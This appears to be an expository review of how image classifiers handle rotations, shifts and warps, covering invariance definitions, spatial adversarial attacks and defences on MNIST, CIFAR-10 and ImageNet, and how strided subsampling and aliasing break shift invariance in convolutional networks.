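# Robustness of Vision Models to Rotations, Shifts and Warps, and Whether Built-in Invariance Delivers It

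## Rotations, shifts and warps, and what it means for a classifier to ignore them

An image classifier is a program that computes a score for every label in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", and returns the label that scores highest for a given picture. If someone turns the picture a few degrees, moves it one pixel to the left or stretches it slightly, a person will still name the same object, but the classifier may return a different label. Researchers have tried since at least 1980 to design classifiers that return the same label after such changes.

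Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Many are first trained on a large general dataset, a step called pretraining, before their developers adapt them to a particular task. One of the two dominant designs, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a small grid of weights. At every position it computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, and these sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, and the last layers pool the results into label scores.

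A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image, for example, becomes 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, usually adds a second vector encoding its position in the grid, and then repeatedly mixes information between patches using self-attention, in which the mixing weights depend on the patches' content. This design came from language processing and has become dominant in vision, but Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that it is more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks are. Convolutional networks are still competitive. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) builds on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that the paper describes as rivaling vision transformers in performance.

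### Moving the points of an image

Mathematically, a picture is a function x(u), where u is a point in the image plane and x(u) is the brightness there (three numbers for a colour picture). The stored file holds samples of this function on a grid of pixels. Shifting the picture by a vector c gives x(u − c): the new brightness at u is the old brightness at the place the content came from. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, combine a shift with a rotation by an angle θ about the centre, which sends the point (u₁, u₂) to

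(u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ + c₁, u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ + c₂).

If R is the rotation, the new picture is x(R⁻¹(u − c)). Shifts and rotations are rigid motions, meaning they preserve the distances between points.

A warp lets the displacement vary from place to place. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, write the warped version of an image x as x(u − τ(u)), where τ(u) is the displacement at the point u. If τ is the same everywhere, the warp is a shift. Distortion comes from differences in τ between neighbouring points, so Bruna and Mallat measure the strength of a warp by the gradient ∇τ(u). If the size of this gradient stays below 1, the warp is reversible. A diffeomorphism is a smooth warp with a smooth inverse. Handwriting is the usual example, since two people's versions of the same digit differ by something close to a warp.

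A quarter turn of a square picture is exact because every pixel lands on a pixel position. At 10°, most pixels land between grid points, so the software has to blend neighbouring values (interpolation). The corners also leave the frame, and Engstrom and colleagues fill the resulting empty wedges with black. A "10° rotation" in an experiment therefore also adds a slight blur and black corners, and a classifier can fail because of any of the three changes.

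Shifts also create a problem at the image border. In a cyclic shift, whatever leaves the picture on one side re-enters on the other. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses cyclic shifts for small images because they lose no information, so any failure comes from the network. For larger photographs, it takes shifted crops from a bigger picture. This is closer to what happens when a camera turns, because new content enters at one border and old content leaves at the other. The second crop therefore can't be computed from the first, and no design can guarantee the same answer when the decisive part of the object has left the frame.

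Turning an object in depth reveals surfaces that the camera never recorded. Walking around a car, for example, brings its far side into view and hides the near side. No formula of the form x(u − τ(u)) can supply those new surfaces. Rotation in the image plane only rearranges pixels that are already there, so a guarantee about it does not extend to a new viewpoint.

### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

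A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group, written C₄. For example, a 90° turn followed by a 180° turn is a 270° turn, and another 90° turn undoes it. In *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025) apply this group to the Mona Lisa. The four resulting images are the painting's orbit, the set of all versions that the group can produce from one image.

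A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every image x. A face recogniser that returns the same name for all four copies of the painting is invariant to quarter turns. A function is equivariant if f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is a fixed operation on the output that corresponds to g. A program that marks the sitter's eyes with dots should be equivariant, because the dots should turn with the painting. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged.

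The network of Hölzl and colleagues has both equivariant and invariant outputs. Its last layers produce four vectors, one per orientation, and a quarter turn of the input moves each vector one place along the cycle. Suppose for simplicity that the vectors are single numbers, 3, 1, 0 and 2. After a quarter turn of the picture they become 2, 3, 1 and 0, which is equivariance. Their sum is 6 both times, which is invariance. But 3, 0, 1 and 2 also add up to 6, so the sum loses information that might have distinguished two objects. For this reason, Hölzl and colleagues use a richer summary than the sum in their invariant version. This loss is also why designers normally stack equivariant layers and leave the invariant step to the end. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein note that a stack of purely invariant layers can express strictly fewer functions.

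Small warps do not form a group. The textbook *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this is because small deformations add up to large ones. Rotations of up to 30° are not a group for the same reason. A classifier that was exactly invariant to every small warp of every image would therefore also be invariant to any large warp that small ones can add up to. That would be a problem for reading digits, because a 1 can be deformed into a 7, as Bruna and Mallat observe. Exact invariance to rotation is also wrong for some tasks, since half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. For warps, the sensible goal is stability, meaning that a small warp should change the output only a little.

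### Full and partial invariance

The definition f(gx) = f(x) covers every image x, including images unlike anything in the training data. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, distinguish this full invariance from a weaker, partial invariance, in which a system gives the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy if the training set contained that pattern or something similar.

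A classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, the strength of each spatial frequency in it, is fully invariant to cyclic shifts. A cyclic shift moves the peaks of the waves that make up the image but doesn't change their strengths, so the classifier's input stays the same. This invariance needs no training and holds for any image, even random noise. But the power spectrum can discard information needed to tell signals apart. Bruna and Mallat mention a single sharp spike and a wave of steadily rising frequency, which are completely different signals with the same power spectrum. Another fully invariant method is canonicalisation, which moves the image to a standard position before classifying it, for instance by centring it on the point where some filter responds most strongly.

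As an example of partial invariance, Azulay and Weiss give a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on shifted copies of its training images. It is invariant only to shifts of those images.

They drew the distinction to answer an objection. Some of their tests shrank a photograph and placed it on a larger black background, which the networks had not seen in training, and a critic could call that unfair. The objection is reasonable if the claim being tested is partial invariance, but not if it is full invariance, which covers unfamiliar pictures too. Many disagreements about whether a network "is" shift-invariant arise because people have different ones of these two properties in mind.

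### Why pixel distance misses geometric change

Most work on classifier robustness studies pixel perturbations, which change pixel values by a bounded amount without moving anything in the image. Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any pixel or by the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, treated as lists of numbers. A geometric change that people barely notice can be very large by these measures.

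Suppose a picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting it cyclically by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, yet a person still sees the same stripes. The largest change to any pixel is 1, the maximum possible, and the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √50,176 = 224, also the maximum for pictures of this size. A plain mid-grey picture is only half as far from the original.

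Shifting a photograph usually changes its pixels less, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and the differences are concentrated along edges. Still, *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) points out that even a small shift can produce an arbitrarily large perturbation in the usual norms. The paper gives 2/255 of the brightness range as a common per-pixel limit in attacks on classifiers of everyday photographs. Shifting the striped picture changes every pixel by more than a hundred times that limit. A defence that covers all pixel perturbations up to 2/255 therefore does not cover a one-pixel shift.

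Alaifari and colleagues instead measure the displacement, which is the greatest distance that any point moves. By this measure the shifted stripes are one pixel away from the original, which agrees much better with what a person sees. But it is not a true distance between pictures, because shifting the stripes by two pixels gives a displacement of two and leaves the picture unchanged. A small displacement can also change how a picture looks, since neighbouring points could move in opposite directions. This is one reason to require that a warp be smooth.

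### Three questions a test can ask

Tests of robustness to geometric change differ in what they count, and the results can look contradictory until one notices this.

One kind of test measures how far the network's output moves, on average, under a typical transformation. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) draw warps at random from a distribution that is as unbiased as possible for a given strength. They compute ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖², the squared change in the output, where τx is the warped image, and take the average or median over many images and warps. This measure is informative about what a network has learned, but it does not show whether the label changes, which also depends on how far the top class's score was ahead of the others before the warp.

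Consistency is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under a randomly chosen transformation from an allowed set. Michaeli and Soudry compare the predictions before and after one random shift, while Zhang compares the predictions for two random shifts of the same image, so their figures are not strictly interchangeable. Consistency also doesn't measure whether the label is right, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" scores 100%.

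Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every transformation in the allowed set. It is the relevant measure if someone is choosing the transformation to cause an error, or if a single failure is serious. Michaeli and Soudry, who call it adversarial accuracy, try all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction and count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every shift.

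Their figures for XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer, illustrate the gap. Its ordinary accuracy is 70.4%, its consistency under cyclic whole-pixel shifts is 83.7%, and its worst-case accuracy is 50.9%. So a random shift changes roughly one answer in six, yet about 72% of the images that the model gets right are still classified correctly under all 169 shifts. If failures were spread independently across images and shifts, practically none would be. The failures must be concentrated in a minority of vulnerable images, which neither consistency nor worst-case accuracy shows on its own.

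Finding the worst case is harder than sampling. A rotation with a shift has only three parameters, so Engstrom and colleagues can try a grid of 775 combinations per image. But a bad angle may lie between two grid points, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. A warp has a displacement for every pixel, which makes the possible warps far too numerous to enumerate, and a failed search for a harmful one does not show that none exists. Showing that requires a certificate, which is a proof that the model's answer for one image cannot change under any transformation in a stated range.

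### Why researchers expected invariance

The expectation is older than modern deep learning. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a layered pattern-recognition network that is an ancestor of today's convolutional networks. Its cells are arranged in planes, and all cells in a plane have the same input connections, repeated at shifted positions. If a pattern moves, a neighbouring cell in the same plane responds instead. A second type of cell responds if any of a small neighbourhood of these cells is active, so a slight movement makes little difference to its response. After three rounds of this, a single cell covers the whole input, and Fukushima concluded that its response is "not affected by the pattern's position at all".

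Each convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, so without subsampling, the sum of the final feature map over all positions would not depend on where the pattern was, and the network would be fully invariant to shifts for any image. Most networks do subsample, keeping only every second value of a feature map, and Azulay and Weiss point out that the argument for invariance ignores this step. The neocognitron already thinned its planes in a similar way, from 16 × 16 cells at the input to 10 × 10, then 6 × 6, and finally one.

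Fukushima also ran a simulation in which he presented the digits 0 to 4 to the network twenty times each, at randomly shifted positions. Afterward, the last layer's responses no longer depended on position. Because the training included shifts, the experiment does not show how much of this invariance came from the architecture and how much from learning. Fukushima saw the random positions only as a harder condition and wrote that fixed positions would have worked as well.

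Data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the training images, later became a second reason to expect invariance. Developers of modern classifiers use it routinely, and the most common form is the random crop. Each time an image comes up in training, the software cuts out a square of random size and position and rescales it to the network's input size. The network is then as likely to receive a given picture as the same picture shifted by one pixel, with the same label. But the crops come only from training images, so they give direct reason to expect only partial invariance.

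Only this second reason applies to a standard vision transformer, because its position vectors tie each patch to an absolute place in the grid, and a one-pixel shift alters the contents of every patch. Both reasons applied to the convolutional networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, but in some of the tests a one-pixel change in position or size still changed the predicted label for nearly 30% of the images.

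## Attack experiments with rotations, shifts and warps

An attack experiment starts from a picture that a classifier labels correctly and searches a permitted set of transformations for one that changes the label. If the search succeeds, anyone can confirm the classifier's error by running it on the transformed picture. A failed search is weaker evidence of robustness, and its strength depends on how the experimenters searched.

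### Rotations and shifts

In a study first posted in 2017 and published in final form in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues attacked convolutional networks trained on three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand categories. The attacker could rotate each image by up to 30° either way and shift it in each direction by up to roughly a tenth of its width, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet images 299 pixels wide.

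They compared three ways of searching this set. The first starts from a random rotation and shift and takes 200 small steps, each changing the angle and shift in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest. The loss measures how badly the network does on a picture, given the correct label. This direction is given by the gradient, and computing it requires access to the network's weights. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. "Worst of 10" tries ten random transformations and keeps the most harmful. Grid search and worst of 10 need only the network's outputs, so an outsider can run them.

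| Accuracy of standard networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untransformed pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did. Under grid search, accuracy fell to 66% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet with shifts alone, and to 25% and 45% with rotations alone. The models classified many images correctly under either transformation alone but misclassified them under a combination of the two.

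The grid figures show that most images have at least one harmful transformation, but they are a poor guide to how often a classifier fails in use. For most images, only a small share of the 775 combinations caused an error, although for a significant minority a fifth or more did. The row for one random transformation is closer to ordinary use, but its tilts were drawn with equal probability from the range up to 30°, and people usually hold cameras straighter than that.

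### Why gradient search misses most failures

On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation, and on CIFAR-10 they lowered it slightly less. This was unexpected because gradient methods are the standard tool for finding pixel perturbations, and they reliably find ones close to the worst case.

To find the reason, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift. The plots have many separate peaks, most of them low, so a search that only moves uphill stops at the nearest one. MNIST has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fool a network are also not contiguous, so it might misclassify an image at 8°, classify it correctly at 11° and misclassify it again at 15°.

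A defence tested only with gradient search can seem robust to rotations and shifts when it isn't. One ImageNet network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, scored 66.0% on untransformed pictures and 66.1% under gradient search, but 32.9% under grid search.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) uses 7,500 transformations per image instead of 775 in some tests to check how much the grid misses between its points. Accuracy fell only slightly further, so the coarser grid seems adequate for this attack space.

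Gradient steps may work poorly because there are so few parameters to adjust. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) let an attack move individual pixels as well as rotate, shift and scale the whole picture. The loss then became much smoother around the starting point, and gradient steps worked well.

### Checking for cropping and black corners

The errors do not come mainly from content leaving the frame, which could cause them without any failure of invariance. Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these padded pictures. Grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

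Shifts alone lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy on the black canvas to 28.0%. The five shifts, equally spaced from −24 to 24 pixels, are all whole numbers, so they should need no interpolation, and blur can't explain this result either.

How the empty space is filled does affect what a network learns. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a network trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black filling kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid attack that also used black filling, but only 40.6% when the attack filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture. Part of the network's apparent robustness to rotation therefore came from its familiarity with black filling.

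None of these controls shows what goes wrong inside the network. The cause could be subsampling or training photographs that are nearly all upright, and an attack would produce the same kind of result in either case.

### Training against the worst case

Data augmentation is the obvious remedy, and the random crops that developers routinely use already help. The ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues scored 31.4% under grid search with random crops and 16.5% without them. They then also trained on random rotations and shifts from the range the attack searches. This nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raised accuracy under attack by less than two points and lowered accuracy on untransformed pictures by ten.

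Augmentation lowers the average error over transformations, but a network can do well on average and still fail at a few angles for each image. Worst-of-10 training is meant to reduce those failures. Each time an image is used in training, this method draws ten random transformations of it, runs the network on all ten and trains only on the one with the highest loss. Training takes roughly six times as long. Grid accuracy on ImageNet rises to 52.8%, and accuracy on untransformed images does not fall.

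Their last defence is a vote, which leaves the network unchanged. The software makes several copies of the picture, each shifted at random by up to 5% of its width and turned by up to 15°, and returns the most frequent label. Since a random transformation is much less harmful than the worst one, the network will often label most of the copies correctly even if an attacker chose the original angle.

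| Accuracy under grid search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, untransformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 76.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% | 66.0% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% | 76.1% |
| Worst-of-10 training with vote | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% | 74.9% |

Training on a wider range of transformations, up to 40°, and adding the vote brought accuracy to 98.5% on MNIST and 81.5% on CIFAR-10. The vote is less useful for a network that handles random transformations badly. Voting lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on untransformed pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%, and the standard MNIST network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

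Yang and colleagues improved worst-case training by also penalising any change in the output. For a picture x with label y, they minimise

loss(f(x′), y) + λ D(f(x′), f(x)),

where x′ is a harmful transformed copy, D measures how far the two sets of label probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Worst-of-10 training without the penalty gave 71.2% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90.4% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With the penalty, these rose to 77.5% and 92.7%. They chose λ by looking at grid accuracy on the test images, which flatters the results a little, but a wide range of values beat training without the penalty.

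The penalty helped even without a search for bad transformations. Applied to one random copy of each picture, it gave 73.5% on CIFAR-10, which was better than unpenalised worst-of-10 training and took much less computation. Gradient search also worked well for choosing x′ during training, giving up to 78.9% on CIFAR-10, even though it is a weak attack on a trained network.

The same study includes an early comparison with a network that has built-in symmetry, in this case equivariance to quarter turns and mirror reflections. When trained without random rotations, this network scored only 16.9% on CIFAR-10 under a grid-search attack. Its guarantee covers turns of 90°, while the attack stayed within 30°, which helps explain the low score. With random rotations in training it reached 71.6%, slightly below the ordinary network trained with the penalty on random copies.

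Yang and colleagues also proved that robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy if the correct label is the same for every transformed version of a picture, the network can represent every invariant function, and training data are unlimited. Under these conditions, the function with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. On SVHN, where the digits naturally appear at varied angles, penalised training raised ordinary accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.4%. The theorem doesn't rule out such a drop, because real training sets are finite.

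### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Accuracy under rotations within ±30° depends on the choice of 30° as the limit. Another method measures how far each picture has to move before its predicted label changes. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) did this two years before the grid experiments.

They needed a single measure for transformations of different kinds, since 5° and 2 pixels are not comparable. The straight-line distance between two pictures does not work well. Once a bright object on a black background has moved far enough not to overlap its old position, the distance stays the same however much further it travels or turns. Fawzi and Frossard instead measure along the way. All the transformed versions of a picture form a curved surface in the space of images, and the distance d(e, g) from the untransformed picture (e) to its version under g is the length of the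 shortest path on that surface. In effect, it adds up the small pixel changes as the picture moves gradually into place. The invariance score of a classifier f on a picture x is

Δ(x) = min d(e, g) / ‖x‖, over all g with f(gx) ≠ f(x),

and the classifier's overall score is the average over many pictures. Manitest computes it by spreading outward from the untransformed picture over a grid of transformations, in order of distance, and stopping at the first change of label.

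On MNIST, with shifts only, a small convolutional network had an invariance score of 1.7. A scattering classifier, whose fixed filters Bruna and Mallat designed to be stable under warps, scored 2.1 with almost the same test error. Fawzi and Frossard also tested a support vector machine, which has no built-in invariance. Adding transformed digits to its training set raised its score for combined shifts, rotations and scalings by around 50%. It then scored higher than the convolutional network, which had trained without transformed digits, and about the same as the scattering classifier. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer convolutional network reduced its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but strongly increased its invariance score, so accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor indicator of invariance.

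The computation Manitest needs grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduces ManiFool, which avoids this by using gradients. At each step, ManiFool computes the pixel change that would most quickly close the gap between the current label's score and another label's. It keeps only the part of that change that a small permitted transformation can produce, applies that transformation to the image, and repeats until the label changes. For combined shifts, rotations and scalings, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 29.5 seconds for Manitest.

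On MNIST, ManiFool comes close to the true minimum, with scores 1% to 9% above Manitest's. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that such a method would, given the many local peaks they had found. There is no such check on ImageNet, where Kanbak and colleagues used ManiFool to rank well-known networks. Deeper networks scored higher within each family, but not always across families, since the 16-layer VGG-16 scored higher than the 18-layer ResNet-18. Robustness to random transformations correlated with these scores but did not give exactly the same ranking.

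ManiFool also produces training examples. One extra pass of training on CIFAR-10 pictures transformed by ManiFool raised a network's score from 1.13 to 1.78, while a pass on randomly transformed pictures raised it to 1.55.

### Warps

A warp attack can move every pixel separately. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, give each pixel p of the new picture a displacement vector d_p that points to a place in the original. The new pixel takes a blend of the four original pixels around that place. Because the blend varies smoothly with d_p, an optimiser can adjust all the displacements at once. To push the picture towards a chosen wrong label t, it minimises

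max(max over i ≠ t of s_i − s_t, 0) + λ Σ ‖d_p − d_q‖,

where s_i is the network's score for label i on the warped picture and the sum runs over neighbouring pixels p and q. The first term reaches zero once t has the highest score. The second is the smoothness penalty, which grows when neighbours move differently. It puts no price on moving the whole picture by the same amount.

The attack produced the target label in more than 98% of cases on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The displacements were largest along the edges of objects. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of ImageNet-type photographs, one original and one warped, for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the warped one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

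ADef, the attack of Alaifari and colleagues, looks for a small displacement more directly. Let g be the score of a rival label minus the score of the current one, which is negative at the start. For a small displacement field d, g changes by approximately Σ D(u)·d(u), where D(u) is the derivative of g with respect to moving the point u. The smallest field that brings this estimate to zero, in the least-squares sense, is

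d(u) = −g D(u) / Σ |D(u)|².

D(u) is the network's sensitivity to the pixel at u multiplied by the slope of the brightness there, so it is zero where the brightness is constant, and the warp concentrates on edges. ADef smooths the field with a Gaussian filter, warps the image with the result and repeats. About four rounds were enough on ImageNet. ADef fooled the networks Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 on about 99% of the images they had classified correctly, and the largest displacement in each image averaged less than 0.6 pixels.

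These warps may not be smooth enough to represent natural deformations. Sun and colleagues found that Xiao's attack tends to shuffle pixels within small regions instead of reshaping the object, whatever the weight of the smoothness penalty. Alaifari and colleagues varied the width of ADef's filter on Inception-v3, counting an attack as successful only if no point moved more than 3 pixels. The success rate was 99% with a filter width of one pixel, 87% with four and 68% with eight. Networks are therefore vulnerable to smooth warps too, but a large part of the near-perfect success rate comes from fine jitter along edges, which a bending or stretching object would not produce. On MNIST, a few of the warped digits had taken on features of the new label, such as a 4 whose top had curved towards a 9, so not every success there is a clear mistake by the network.

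### Whether training against pixel perturbations helps

Many robust classifiers are trained on pixel perturbations optimised to cause errors. This training does little to protect them against rotations and shifts. Under the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues, a network trained this way scored 1.2% on MNIST, far below the standard network's 26.0%, and 6.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with the standard network's 2.8%. When they combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the drops in accuracy roughly added up.

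*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with newer training methods and a grid of 300 transformations. Networks trained against pixel perturbations kept 15.5% to 18.5% accuracy, an undefended network kept 25.9%, and networks trained against rotations and shifts kept about 82%. For undefended networks, Engstrom and colleagues had measured only 2.8%, and Yang and colleagues only 9.5%. The papers use different networks and grids, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.

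Training against pixel perturbations did make networks more robust to warps. ADef succeeded on nearly all images against two ordinary MNIST networks, but on only 7% and 20% when the same designs had been trained against pixel perturbations. Training on ADef's own warps helped less, leaving success rates of 54% and 45%, though Alaifari and colleagues wanted to see this tested on ImageNet before drawing conclusions. Xiao and colleagues stressed that their warps still succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases against pixel-trained networks, many times the rate of pixel attacks on MNIST, but this is far below their rate of nearly 100% against undefended networks.

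Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of geometric attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs. As they strengthened the pixel training, accuracy under warps rose steadily, while accuracy under rotations and shifts tended to fall. They connect this with the parts of the image that each network relies on. Pixel-trained networks respond mainly to a sparse set of points along an object's outline, whereas networks trained on rotations are sensitive to much more of the image. This explanation fits the measurements, but it rests on comparing sensitivity maps, and no experiment changed what the networks rely on to test whether their robustness changed too.

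Simple filtering is an unreliable defence against warps. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, averaging each pixel with its neighbours restored the right label for 45% to 80% of the warped pictures. When they added the averaging step to the network and attacked the combination, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

### Newer models

Nearly all the networks in these experiments use designs from 2016 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the full rotation-and-shift grid on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment is Michaeli and Soudry's search over shifts. The larger of their two standard vision transformers lost 14% of its accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shifts, while a version redesigned to limit aliasing lost less than 1%. Another design, which guarantees the same answer for whole-pixel shifts, lost no accuracy under them but did slightly worse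 than the standard models when the attack used half-pixel steps.

Recent work on warps concerns vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) tests these models with distortions that imitate wrinkles in a surface and finds them still vulnerable. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests its detector on five attacks against three such models, including a displacement-field attack with a smoothness penalty. Both studies deal with warps, so the effect of a 20° tilt chosen by an attacker remains unmeasured for current models.

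## Why convolution alone does not give shift invariance

Engstrom and colleagues found errors under whole-pixel shifts that neither cropping nor blur explains. One cause, known from sampling theory, lies inside the network and can be demonstrated with a signal of a few numbers.

### Convolution followed by a sum

Let r(x) be the value of a feature map at position x. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so moving the image by δ also moves r by δ. This remains true after any number of convolutions and nonlinearities that act on each value separately, such as ReLU. The sum Σ r(x) over all positions doesn't change, because the shift only moves the values being added. Many networks end with global average pooling, which divides this sum by the number of positions.

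Apart from border effects, the argument holds for any image and any weights. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and its predictions were fully invariant even for images shrunk to sizes not used in training. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to a version with subsampling.

Designers subsample anyway because keeping every second value in each direction cuts the map, and the next layer's computation, to a quarter. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, illustrate the problem by applying the filter (1, 0, 1) to a row of ten numbers, all zero except for a 1 and a 2 in the middle. The full output is 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0. With a stride of 2, it is 0, 1, 1, 0, which sums to 2. If the input moves one place to the right, the strided output becomes 0, 0, 2, 2, which sums to 4. If it moves two places, the strided output is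 0, 0, 1, 1, which is the original strided output shifted by one place.

The output is therefore guaranteed to be a shifted copy only if the input moves by a multiple of the stride. The strides of successive layers multiply, so with a total stride of s in both directions, only one shift in s² is guaranteed to be exact. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, at 60, which leaves one shift in 3,600. In a network that Zhang examined on CIFAR-10, five rounds of subsampling bring the total stride to 32, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image, so the only cyclic shift guaranteed to be exact is the one that leaves the image unchanged.

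Some networks, such as VGG-16, pass their last feature map to layers with a separate weight for every position instead of summing over positions. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced those layers with global average pooling, and the average relative loss under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05. A periodic pattern remained, in which the output recovers whenever the shift is a multiple of the pooling window. They trace this pattern to the pooling layers.

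In networks without a final sum, subsampling can even improve shift invariance because it shrinks movement. With a total stride of 8, an eight-pixel shift moves the last feature map by one place. Mouton and colleagues found this benefit on CIFAR-10 only when enough smoothing came before the subsampling. They compared the networks' outputs before and after shifts of up to ten pixels. With 5 × 5 pooling windows, the similarity rose from 0.62 without subsampling to 0.79 with a total stride of 8. With 2 × 2 windows, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61.

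### When the sum survives subsampling

Smoothing matters because it makes the discarded values predictable from the ones that remain. Let xᵢ be the positions that the layer keeps, and suppose that a fixed interpolation rule B recovers the whole map from them:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

Azulay and Weiss call such a map shiftable. Summing both sides over all positions x and changing the order of summation gives

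Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the total weight of the interpolation rule, the same for every kept position. The left side does not change when the image shifts, and K is a constant, so the sum over the kept positions does not change either. The individual samples still do.

The Shannon-Nyquist theorem gives the condition for such interpolation: the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. With one sample per pixel, a map can hold waves of up to half a cycle per pixel, a pattern that alternates at every pixel. With a stride of 2, the limit is a quarter of a cycle per pixel. Faster waves turn into slower ones, which is called aliasing. In the extreme case, a picture of one-pixel black and white stripes sampled at every second pixel comes out entirely black or entirely white, depending on which pixel the sampling starts from.

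The proof extends to some warps. If the parts of an object move by different amounts but the area around each part moves as a block, each part's contribution to the sum stays the same.

Interpolation is sufficient, but keeping the sum unchanged under shifts requires less. A formula in Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, implies that for a one-dimensional map with stride 2, the even positions add up to (S + A)/2 and the odd positions to (S − A)/2, where S is the ordinary sum of the map and A is the sum with alternating signs. The even and odd sums are equal when A is zero, so a filter only has to remove the highest-frequency wave, which even a very short blur can do.

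### A spike, a blur and a threshold

Suppose a feature map is zero except for a single 1, and a layer keeps only the even positions. The samples sum to 1 if the 1 is at position 4, but to 0 if it is at position 5. If the layer first blurs the map with the weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), so that each new value is half the old one plus a quarter of each neighbour, the samples sum to 1/2 in both cases.

| | Spike at position 4 | Spike at position 5 |
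| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples at positions 4 and 6, no blur | 1, 0 (sum 1) | 0, 0 (sum 0) |
| Blurred map at positions 3 to 6 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Samples at positions 4 and 6 | 1/2, 0 (sum 1/2) | 1/4, 1/4 (sum 1/2) |
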